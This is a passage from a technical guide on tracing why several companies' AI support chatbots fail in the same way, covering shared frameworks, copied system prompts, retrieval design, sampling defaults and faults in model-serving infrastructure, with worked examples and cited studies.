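Cemri and colleagues also redesigned some of the systems. In ChatDev, whose agents play the roles of staff in a software company, they rewrote the role prompts to enforce the hierarchy and changed the workflow so that work could go back to an earlier stage. ChatDev's results improved by 15.6%. These changes did not involve replacing the model, so the original design must have contributed to the failures. Many failures remained, and the researchers concluded that simple fixes were not enough. The remaining failures might come from the model or from parts of the design that nobody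 had changed.

### How often companies share a framework

A framework can explain a shared failure only if the affected companies actually use it. The best figures come from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed people building AI agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of the surveyed systems in production or pilot use, 61% relied on an outside framework. LangChain and its companion LangGraph accounted for 25%, and CrewAI for 10.7%. But 17 of the 20 interviewed teams had written their own harness and called the model directly. Two of the other three used LangChain or LangGraph, and one used DSPy.

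The teams gave several reasons for writing their own orchestration code: frameworks didn't fit their internal systems, the basic loop was simple enough to write without one, and some companies' security policies ruled out certain outside libraries. Two teams started with a framework such as CrewAI and moved to their own code before full deployment.

Neither sample is good enough to estimate how common frameworks are across the industry. The study describes 86 deployed systems, but only 29 responses cover frameworks, so LangChain's 25% represents about seven teams. The researchers recruited survey participants through a Berkeley summit, an industry meetup, an online course and their professional networks. They started their search for interviewees with large technology companies they already knew, then expanded from there. Large companies may be better able to write and maintain their own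 harnesses, which could explain part of the gap between the two results. Pan and colleagues present their findings as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of prevalence.

Even so, the interviews weaken the assumption that companies with similar failures probably share a framework. An established product with its own engineering team may be more likely to use a custom harness, while a common framework or template is more plausible for three small ticket sellers that each launched a chatbot in a month.

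We learn more from finding a shared component when few products use it. Suppose a quarter of all ticket chatbots use LangChain and half use the suspect model. Three chatbots picked at random would all use LangChain about 1.6% of the time (0.25³), but they would all use the suspect model 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Finding LangChain in all three failing chatbots would therefore be a better reason to investigate than finding the suspect model in all three. This reasoning works only if the analyst chose the component in advance. A modern software product may depend on hundreds of packages, so someone who compares them all will almost certainly find a few in common.

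A custom harness isn't necessarily independent. Its developers may have copied code from a tutorial, kept the prompts from a prototype built on a framework, or asked a coding agent to write it. Ron and colleagues found that coding agents from different companies often made the same mistake. If LangChain is missing from a company's list of packages, the analyst can rule it out as an installed library, but the product may still share code with others.

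### Copied prompts and similar prompts

Companies can share a system prompt without sharing any software. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, gathered by four community projects. Most were leaked or reconstructed. To look for copying between vendors, the researchers took the longest prompt for each vendor and type of product, which left 95, and listed every run of five consecutive words in each. Independently written prompts may share a word such as "refund", but they are much less likely to share many of the same five-word runs.

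The study used two measures of overlap. Jaccard similarity is the number of runs that appear in both prompts divided by the number that appear in either. Containment is the share of one prompt's runs that also appear in the other. Containment is more useful when the prompts differ greatly in length, because a short prompt copied whole into a long one scores 100% on containment but low on Jaccard similarity.

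The highest overlap was between two coding agents, Cline and RooCode, at 54% containment. This is a helpful check on the method, since RooCode began as an acknowledged copy of Cline's code. Tencent's CodeBuddy had 50% containment with Cline, and their prompts' opening sentences were identical except for the assistant's name. The third-highest overlap, at 40%, was between Anthropic's Chrome assistant and Perplexity's browser assistant. Their instructions for resisting malicious web pages cover the same threats in the same order and in similar words. The researchers couldn't tell whether one company had drawn on the other or both had followed a common convention.

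Such cases were rare. The ninth most similar pair of vendors had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.05, so nearly all pairs shared very little text. The collection is mostly chat assistants, coding agents and short prompts for narrow uses, many of them from well-known companies. Smaller firms that build support chatbots from templates may copy more.

Many prompts were alike in meaning or layout rather than wording. The researchers used a small language model to score how similar two prompts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The coding agents Devin and Amp scored 0.915, though their Jaccard similarity was only 0.014. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI scored 0.871, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.002. Across all pairs, similar meaning and copied wording were only weakly related (r = 0.175). The researchers also compared headings, lists and tags, and found more pairs with similar layouts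 and almost no shared text, such as Amazon's Kiro and Microsoft's Word Copilot.

The refund chatbots could fail in the same way without having identical instructions. The airline might write "always give the customer a definite answer" and the rail operator "never say that you don't know". Both instructions could push a model to invent a refund period, but a search for copied text would not find them. Patsakis and colleagues show how often prompts resemble each other, but they did not test whether differences between prompts changed what the products did, so we can't tell from their results how often the resemblance affects the products' behavior.

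Public code repositories contain more exact copying. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (Li, Masri and colleagues, 2025) examined 24,800 prompts in 92 repositories created between late 2021 and late 2023, and found that 10.1% were exact duplicates. Most duplicates were within a single repository, but 15 of the 92 repositories (16.3%) shared at least one prompt with another. These were mainly collections that people had published for others to reuse, so they are better evidence of how prompts spread than of what companies deploy.

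*From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) used prompts from open-source applications, which are closer to finished products. Removing duplicates cut the set by 22%, from 5,816 to 4,540, although some of those duplicates may have come from the same project. Both studies counted only identical prompts, so they would miss a copy in which a company had changed the name at the top.

Prompts can also become similar because the same model helped write them. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 45% of the 53 teams that answered a question about prompts had drafted them by hand with help from a language model. If two ticket companies ask the same model for a refund chatbot's instructions, both drafts might include the same invented 60-day example. The prompt would be the immediate cause of the failure, but the example would have come from a model. Neither company would have copied the other,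 and replacing the model that answers customers wouldn't remove the example.

### Comparing two companies' code and prompts

An analyst can start with each company's dependency list, the file that names the outside packages its software uses. Many lists give only a range of acceptable versions, so the analyst should ask for the lock file, which records the exact version of each package, as it stood on the date of the failure. Two products can use the same harness and still behave quite differently if they run different versions of it. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 in two versions of Codex CLI and found that accuracy was about 40% higher with version 0.122 than with version 0.130.0. In the later version, the agent issued about two-thirds as many commands and produced a quarter as much text.

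A package on the list may have nothing to do with the failure. For example, the airline might use LangChain only to summarise customer surveys. The logs of a failed conversation should show which code handled it. The analyst can then read the parts of that code that shorten the conversation, describe the tools, retry after an error and end the run. The framework's default settings need a separate check.

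The next step is to compare the prompts. Suppose the two companies have these:

- **Airline:** "You are a helpful support agent. Answer refund questions politely. For example, tell customers they can claim a full refund within 60 days."
- **Rail operator:** "You are a friendly rail assistant. For example, tell customers they can claim a full refund within 60 days."

Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the airline's prompt has 23 words. A five-word run can start at any of the first 19, so it has 19 runs. The rail operator's prompt has 19 words and 15 runs. The last 13 words of the two prompts are identical, which gives 9 shared runs. The number of different runs across both prompts is 19 + 15 − 9 = 25. The scores are:

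- Jaccard similarity: 9 / 25 = 0.36
- Containment of the rail operator's prompt in the airline's: 9 / 15 = 60%
- Containment of the airline's prompt in the rail operator's: 9 / 19 = 47%

These scores are high, but the matching words matter more, and here they include the false rule. If the prompts had shared a paragraph about greeting customers politely, the scores could have been just as high, but the copying would have had nothing to do with refunds.

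A low score can also hide an important match. If the rail operator's prompt were 5,000 words long and contained the same 13 words, only 9 of its 4,996 runs would match, or about 0.2%. An analyst who set a minimum score of 20% would discard the one sentence that explains the failure. It is safer to list and read every shared passage, then search each prompt separately for other ways of stating the rule, such as "two months" or "all your money back". The analyst should run the same comparison on chatbots that don't have the failure. If half of them contain the same sentence and still quote the correct policy, the sentence probably isn't enough to explain the failure.

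Finally, the analyst needs to know whether the prompts are complete. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude models, and Patsakis and colleagues compared five of them with leaked versions. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, about 6.6 times as many. In four of the five pairs, the leaked version contained between 76% and 94% of the published text's five-word runs, which suggests that the leaks were at least partly genuine. In the fifth, it contained 38%. Much of the additional material covered tools and how to use them. Text on that subject made up an average of 57% of the leaked prompts and 17% of the published ones.

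Nobody has verified the leaked versions, and all five pairs come from one company. But if the leaks are roughly accurate, two companies' published prompts could have nothing in common while their products shared thousands of words of tool instructions. A better source is a log of the complete input the model service received when the failure occurred, including the tool descriptions and any summary of the earlier conversation. If the 60-day rule is already in that input, the analyst can trace which component added it.

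## Check for a shared retrieval design

The airline and the rail operator may share no code or prompt text but still prepare, search and present their policy documents in much the same way. Most RAG systems follow the same five steps, and a fault in any step can produce similar errors in products that run on different models.

### Where a retrieval system can fail

*Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with retrieval, in the versions available on 22 May 2024. It identifies 546 defects and groups them into 18 patterns, several of which belong to a particular step.

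First, software splits the documents into short passages, called chunks. One application, FastGPT, cut documents after a set number of characters, which could break a table in two. An airline with this fault might store "full refund within 60 days" in one chunk and "unused tickets only" in the next, and later give the model only the first. AutoGPT skipped files of fewer than 150 characters, so it would never store a one-line notice about a policy change. Faults of this kind affected 22 of the 100 applications.

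Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that chunks on similar subjects have similar vectors. Fifteen applications prepared text badly for this step. Anything-LLM, for example, cut some words in half. Eight could give two documents the same vector, and the later document overwrote the earlier one. A ticket seller that loaded its refund terms for group bookings could lose its ordinary refund terms.

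When a customer asks a question, the system embeds it too and ranks the chunks by how close their vectors are to the question's. The closest chunk isn't always relevant. ChatDocs returned cooking recipes for a query about climate change because both mentioned temperature. A question about refunds could similarly bring up an expired promotion. Imprecise retrieval affected 45 applications.

The system then inserts the top passages into the model's input. If they don't all fit, it may cut the one that contains the answer. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this a packing failure and counts it separately from a failure to find the passage. In 85 of the applications that Shao and colleagues studied, the input could exceed the model's limit. That figure is probably out of date, since newer models accept much longer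 inputs.

Finally, the prompt tells the model to answer from the passages. If the instruction is vague, the model may add its own material. ChatIQ, a chatbot for the messaging service Slack, correctly retrieved an email about a meeting to discuss a work plan, but its answer added an annual gathering and a training plan that weren't in the email. Seventy-seven applications had prompts with unclear context.

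Faults this common are weak evidence of a shared source, and so is the use of a popular framework. If three ticket sellers all cut their documents after the same unusual number of characters, that would be stronger evidence.

The study can't show how often the model was at fault because Shao and colleagues looked only for integration failures, which they defined as failures that developers could alleviate by changing how the components work together. ChatIQ's invented agenda qualifies because a stricter prompt would make it less likely, although a better model might not have invented one. Also, 82 of the applications used OpenAI's GPT models, so there were few chances to see whether the same designs fail with other models. Retrieval is still a common source of trouble in newer work, and was the most frequent starting point in the incident reports that Paul and Nandy collected.

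### How misses and model errors combine

Suppose we call it a hit when the passage that answers the question reaches the model, and a miss when it doesn't. The overall failure rate is then

P(fail) = P(miss) × P(fail given miss) + P(hit) × P(fail given hit).

Suppose the airline's retrieval system misses on 20% of refund questions, and the chatbot gives a false answer 60% of the time after a miss and 5% of the time after a hit. The chatbot then answers 16% of refund questions falsely (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16). Three quarters of those false answers (0.12 / 0.16) follow a miss, which seems to establish that retrieval is at fault.

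Suppose the airline keeps its retrieval system but switches to a model that usually declines to answer when evidence is missing, so that only 10% of misses lead to a false answer. The total falls to 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06, or 6%. Perfect retrieval with the original model would lower it to 5%. It can therefore be true both that retrieval caused the false answers and that the model should have declined. Fixing retrieval removes 11 of the 16 percentage points and changing the model removes 10, so these reductions can't be treated as shares of blame that add up to 100%.

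Whether a model declines to answer also depends on the deployer, because an instruction such as "always give the customer a definite answer" discourages declining. When the model does decline, its reply no longer matches the failure signature, but the passenger still has no answer.

To estimate these rates, an analyst needs logs of successful conversations as well as failed ones. From the failed ones alone, the analyst would learn that 75% followed a miss, but not that fewer than 10% of the successful ones followed one (0.08 / 0.84). The 5% figure for perfect retrieval assumes that the questions are otherwise alike. If a policy is hard to find because the airline wrote it badly, the model may misread it even when the system retrieves it.

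### Whether the passages were enough

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, measured failures with and without adequate evidence. They call context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. Passages that only mention refunds are insufficient, as are passages that contradict each other with no way to tell which applies. The researchers tested five models on 115 difficult questions with passages attached. They labeled the passages sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for 52. The last column below is calculated from their percentages.

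| Model | Wrong with sufficient context | Wrong with insufficient context | Share of wrong answers that followed insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 70% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 48% |

Every model had the same passages, yet the share of errors that an analyst might attribute to retrieval ranges from 48% to 90%. An analyst who had studied only Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably have recommended a better search system, while one who had studied only GPT-4o would have been much less sure. The samples are small (Claude's 3.2% is two questions) and the models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different. But for any model, the share of failures that follow a miss depends on the model as well as on retrieval.

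With insufficient context, the models declined between 50% and 73% of the time. Retrieval itself may make them less likely to decline. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no passages, but only 18.6% of questions when it had some. Part of that drop is welcome, because the passages often contained the answer. But Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may increase a model's confidence. If so, a poor search could lead a chatbot to invent a rule when it would otherwise have declined.

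Context can also be sufficient but wrong, because the definition requires an answer that is plausible but not necessarily true. An expired promotion that offers refunds for 60 days would qualify. For the refund chatbots, only the current policy should count as a hit.

### Legal research tools

The best-documented comparison of similar commercial products comes from law. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). They registered 202 questions in advance and scored the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than a sixth of the questions, and Westlaw on about a third.

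The tools list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could compare these with the answers and look for likely causes of hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. A hallucination could have several causes.

Two products can make the same error for different reasons. Lexis+ AI and Practical Law AI both applied the "undue burden" standard to abortion cases, although the US Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. Lexis+ AI apparently used an unsuitable source, since it relied on a case that described the old standard. Practical Law AI cited three articles that all discussed the reversal, so it apparently misinterpreted a suitable source, though the researchers couldn't see which parts of the articles had reached the model.

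All three products searched legal documents and passed the results to a language model, but that shared design may not have caused their errors. The products may also have used the same model, since Magesh and colleagues could identify the likely model behind only one of them (Westlaw's, apparently GPT-4). Two of the three also came from one company. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more than any of the tools, so retrieval probably prevented more errors than it caused.

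Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, later tested the tools that LexisNexis and Westlaw sell for comparing laws across US states. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, Lexis+ AI was right 64% of the time and Westlaw 58%. Their errors were nearly opposite, although the scores alone could suggest a shared weakness. Westlaw identified 91% of the provisions that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI identified only 29% of the provisions. Westlaw also limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to leave out most of the explanation they gave the other tools.

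These product tests can't separate the effects of the model from those of the retrieval system. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) analysed systems that paired each of four models with each of two search methods: BM25, which matches words, and E5, which compares embeddings. The table gives the share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, for questions about the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and a French-language civil code.

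| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |

Changing from BM25 to E5 lowered GPT-4's rate on both sets of questions and raised GPT-5's on both. An analyst would have blamed E5 after seeing only the GPT-5 systems, or BM25 after seeing only the GPT-4 systems. But the result depends on the measure. When Das and colleagues counted only contradicted claims, GPT-5 did better with E5 than with BM25 on the GDPR questions (5.3% against 10.7%). Some of these stricter rates are higher than the broad ones, which the definitions don't seem to allow, so the exact figures need caution.

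### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger test with the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to news questions in 14 languages. They found significant issues in 45% of answers and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%. According to the EBU's press release, 20% had major accuracy problems, including outdated information.

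The EBU called the failings systemic, and sourcing errors in several companies' products suggest a weakness in how assistants find and cite articles. But Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, and a design shared by all four assistants can't explain that gap.

A smaller test in 2026 compared chatbots with the AI summaries that appear above search results. NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the summaries did worse. The summaries may depend more on what the search returns, but they may also run on smaller, faster models.

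None of these news tests held the model constant while changing the retrieval design. Similar errors across companies make a shared design a plausible cause, but different models often make the same mistakes anyway, and recent news is hard for any system. The companies also disclose little about their retrieval, so their designs may be only broadly similar. There is also evidence that the models contribute to errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a finding that invented legal citations did not consistently decline over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced more of them than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

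### Supply the correct passage by hand

An analyst with access to a product can test retrieval directly, starting by looking for the passage that should have answered the customer's question. If the airline has no document on refunds for used tickets, the gap is in its documents, not in the search method.

If the correct passage exists, the analyst reruns each failed conversation twice, once with that passage in place of the retrieved ones and once with no passage. The analyst keeps the model, prompt and settings the same, and puts the correct passage where the harness would normally put retrieved passages.

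| Correct passage supplied | No passage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Chatbot declines | The original passages misled the model, and may contain the false rule |
| Correct answer | False rule | Retrieval missed the policy, and the model or prompt supplied the rule |
| False rule | False rule | The fault lies in the model or prompt, and better retrieval won't cure it |
| False rule | Chatbot declines | The model misreads the policy, or the policy is ambiguous |

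The analyst should also rerun each conversation with its original passages, because an intermittent failure can disappear by chance. Twenty runs under each condition would give a rough comparison. Another useful test is to add the correct passage to the original ones instead of replacing them. If the false rule returns, the other passages caused the error even though the chatbot had the correct policy.

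A correct answer in the first column doesn't rule out a model fault, because a clear policy statement can prevent an error that returns whenever the search fails to find that statement. A failure in that column doesn't always mean that the model repeated the false rule. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classified 2,588 failures by four small models that had the correct passage. In most, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage, but 24% of the largest model's failures were refusals. The analyst should record refusals separately, since they need a different fix.

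An analyst with only logs can apply a rule from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). An error is a retrieval failure if the retrieved passages lack the necessary evidence, and a generation failure if they contain it but the answer departs from it. If neither applies, a person checks whether the answer was wrong. The rule identified the planted cause in 91% of 600 simulated errors, but real errors may be less clear-cut. Under this rule, missing evidence always counts as a retrieval failure, even when the model should have declined to answer.

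Agents that search several times are harder to diagnose because a bad first result can spoil later searches. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) planted faults at known steps and tested several ways of locating them. One method, which checked how well the retrieved passages covered the question, attributed 96% of failures to the first search. It correctly located 91% of the faults planted there, but none of those in the second or third search. No method located more than 48% of the later faults in these runs, though the best reached 59% in a separate set. For such agents, the analyst should therefore supply the correct passage at each search in turn.

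Running these tests on all three ticket companies' systems shows whether their failures have the same cause. If the airline's system loses the refund policy when it splits the documents and the rail operator's system ranks it too low, the two companies have separate faults to repair. If all three systems cut the policy off at the same character count, the analyst should find out who chose that number.

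## Check default settings and how the model is served

The three ticket companies may never have set a temperature or reasoning effort. If so, their chatbots use the defaults of the model service or an orchestration framework, and those defaults can cause similar failures in products that have nothing else in common. The companies may also be using the same faulty model service.

### What temperature does

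Before each word of a reply, the model gives every candidate word a score. The serving software turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i ∝ exp(z_i / T)

Here z_i is the score of candidate i and T is the temperature. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the software scales the results so that they add up to 1. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one shrinks them. At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged.

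Suppose the airline allows refund claims for 24 hours, and its chatbot has just written "You can claim a refund within". The next word can be either "24" or "60". The table shows how often the software picks "60" when the model gives "24" a score of 2 and "60" a score of 0, and how often it does so when the scores are swapped.

| Temperature | "60" scores 0, "24" scores 2 | "60" scores 2, "24" scores 0 |
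|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| 1.5 | 20.9% | 79.1% |

With the first set of scores, three companies that leave the temperature at 1 will each give the wrong period about 12% of the time. A fourth company that sets it to 0.5 will do so less than 2% of the time and may appear to have a better model, even though it uses the same one. Products built on different models can also have similar error rates. If a rival model's scores are 2.2 apart instead of 2, its error rate at a temperature of 1 is 10%.

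The default explains only part of this. "60" also needed a score high enough to appear, which could have come from the model's training, the system prompt or a retrieved passage. In the second set of scores, the false rule ranks higher, so lowering the temperature makes the failure more common.

### Current defaults

A default temperature of 1.0 has been common. An older Anthropic API reference lists it for Claude, and Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* lists it for Gemini 3. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message indicating that GPT-5 mini accepts only a temperature of 1. Products built on models from three competing companies could therefore have run at the same temperature without any deployer choosing it.

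Deployers can no longer choose with many recent models. The table lists the settings given in the developers' own documentation, where some companies call reasoning effort "effort" and others call it "thinking level".

| Model | Can the deployer set a temperature? | Reasoning if the deployer sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | No, any value but the default returns an error | On, at high effort |
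| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Setting one can return an error | On |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Medium effort |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Deprecated | High |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Deprecated | Minimal |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Deprecated | Medium |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen | Google tells developers to remove it | High |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | Google tells developers to remove it | Medium |

Anthropic says the restriction on Claude already applied to Opus 4.7. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless reasoning effort is "none", an option that GPT-6 Luna has but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack. Google deprecated the setting on 21 July 2026. Schmalbach, a software developer who blogs about language models, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests that set a temperature but ignore the value. According to Schmalbach, Google plans to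 return an error in later generations.

When a service ignores a setting instead of returning an error, the deployer gets no signal that anything has changed. The airline's configuration file might still specify 0.2 long after that number stopped having any effect. This can happen without any change to the airline's code. On 8 October 2026, Google began automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

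Reasoning defaults have changed too. Thinking was off by default on Claude Opus 4.8 and is on by default on Opus 5. On Opus 5.5, developers can't turn it off, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Google Cloud warns developers moving from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to Gemini 3.5 Flash that the default reasoning level drops from high to medium. Anthropic also changed the default effort in its coding tool, Claude Code, during 2026. If several companies upgrade in the same month and none sets the effort, their products will all start to reason more, or less, at about the same time.

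Frameworks and gateways (services that pass requests on to many models) add another layer:

| Software | What it does with the settings |
|---|---|
| LangChain, with Gemini models | Uses the model's default thinking level if the deployer sets none |
| Agno, with Claude models | Until May 2026, dropped a temperature of 0 and used the API's default |
| OpenRouter, with Claude Opus 4.7 | Ignores the temperature |
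| OpenRouter, with Claude 4.6 and newer | Until 22 June 2026, ignored its own reasoning effort setting |

LangChain's reference documentation lists the default for Gemini 3 and later as "high", which is wrong for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon. An analyst should therefore look up the default for the exact model in its developer's documentation. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a bug in the Agno framework. The code checked whether the temperature was "true", and Python treats zero as false. Developers who had asked for the least random output therefore got a temperature near 1.0, with no warning. The bug affected every product that combined Agno, Claude and a temperature of 0, and an analyst who read only the deployers' settings would have ruled out temperature as a cause. OpenRouter's entry on the effort setting describes a similar problem.

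### Experiments that vary the temperature

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) studied a precisely identifiable failure, in which a model writes code that relies on a software package that doesn't exist. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. The average share of named packages that were invented was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. Raising the temperature increased this share.

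They also took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. The names that never returned look like rare random outputs. The names that returned every time look like highly probable ones, since even a name with an 80% chance of appearing would turn up in all ten runs only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A single average rate can therefore combine failures that a lower temperature would mostly remove with failures that it would leave in place.

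Renze and Guven (2024) found a much smaller effect in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. They gave nine models multiple-choice questions and saw no statistically significant change in accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1. The task may explain the difference, since a model choosing from a few answers can word its reasoning in many ways and still arrive at the same letter, while an error in any part of a package name makes the name wrong. An invented refund period in a free-text reply is probably more like a wrong package name, but both studies used models that are now old.

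For newer models, the warnings are about setting the temperature too low. Google strongly recommends leaving Gemini 3's temperature at 1.0, because a lower value may cause looping or worse results, especially in complex mathematics and reasoning. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, investigated odd benchmark scores that users had reported since the release of K2 Thinking. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company attributes a significant portion of them to misused sampling settings. Its API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons. Neither company published failure counts by temperature, so these statements are weaker evidence than the experiments, but they make it risky to assume that a lower temperature is safer.

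### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies

Setting T = 0 would make the formula divide by zero, so serving software takes the highest-scoring word every time instead. The same input should then always give the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't. Anthropic warned in its older API reference that results at 0.0 are not fully deterministic. Google Cloud offers a fixed seed, a number that starts the random draws from the same place, but doesn't guarantee identical output with it either.

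One reason is that computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. For example, in ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A busy service processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If "24" and "60" have almost equal scores, the rounding may determine which scores higher. Once one word differs, the rest of the reply can differ too.

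In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 word fragments. They then diverged, as 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the calculations with versions that don't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same.

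So one correct reply from a refund chatbot at temperature 0 doesn't refute a customer's complaint, because the airline's service may have been busier when the customer asked.

### Faults in the model service

Rounding produces small differences even when everything works as intended. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the company's service in August and September 2025.

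From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 were misrouted to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer input limit. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load increased that share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. The routing also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people had a run of bad replies while others noticed nothing.

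On 25 August a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips began to give high probabilities to word fragments that should almost never appear. Some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The remaining bug was in the step that selects the most probable words before the random draw. Part of the software used 16-bit numbers and part used 32-bit numbers, so the two parts could rank different words highest. An approximate sorting method made this worse and sometimes dropped the most probable word. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for words that went missing at temperature 0, and engineers removed it the following August because they thought they had fixed the cause. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether a debugging tool was running.

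Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident record, lists the Claude API, the claude.ai chatbot and Claude Code among the affected products. Deployers that used the API had the same faults in their own products, regardless of how carefully they wrote their prompts. Someone comparing products at the time would have found strange output in several companies' Claude-based tools and little in tools built on other models. The repairs were to routing, configuration and sampling code, even though that pattern points to the model. A temperature sweep would not have identified the cause, since a service that drops the most probable word can fail at any temperature.

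Comparing hosts would have helped more. The routing bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud. The TPU misconfiguration and the sorting bug did not affect either platform. But this variation also slowed the diagnosis. According to McAllister, each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so users' reports seemed contradictory. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that outside engineers pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware.

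### Differences between hosts of one open model

Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison because anyone with suitable hardware can run the same weights. In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b through about a dozen services on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists scores of 93.3% for six commercial hosts, 83.3% for Amazon's service, 80% for Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% for CompactifAI.

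CompactifAI sells compressed models, so it was probably not running the original weights, and its score is weak evidence about serving. Azure's result is more informative. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure was using an old version of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, which ignored the effort setting and ran every request at medium. Customers who had asked for high effort could have blamed the model, because their own settings would have looked correct.

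Moonshot AI built its K2 Vendor Verifier to find such differences in tool calls. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of the test, replays a fixed set of conversations on a host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API. It checks whether the model called a tool at the same points and whether each call was well formed. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports that, in results from 15 November 2025, K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's standard service, 1,984 on its faster one and 1,703 on Fireworks, an American host. Every call was valid.

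The gap between Moonshot's two services gives a rough idea of how much the count normally varies. The Fireworks count was 13% below the standard service's, a much larger gap. If the same thing happened to a ticket seller's chatbot, it would more often answer without looking up the booking. The logs would contain no errors, because every call the model did make would be correct.

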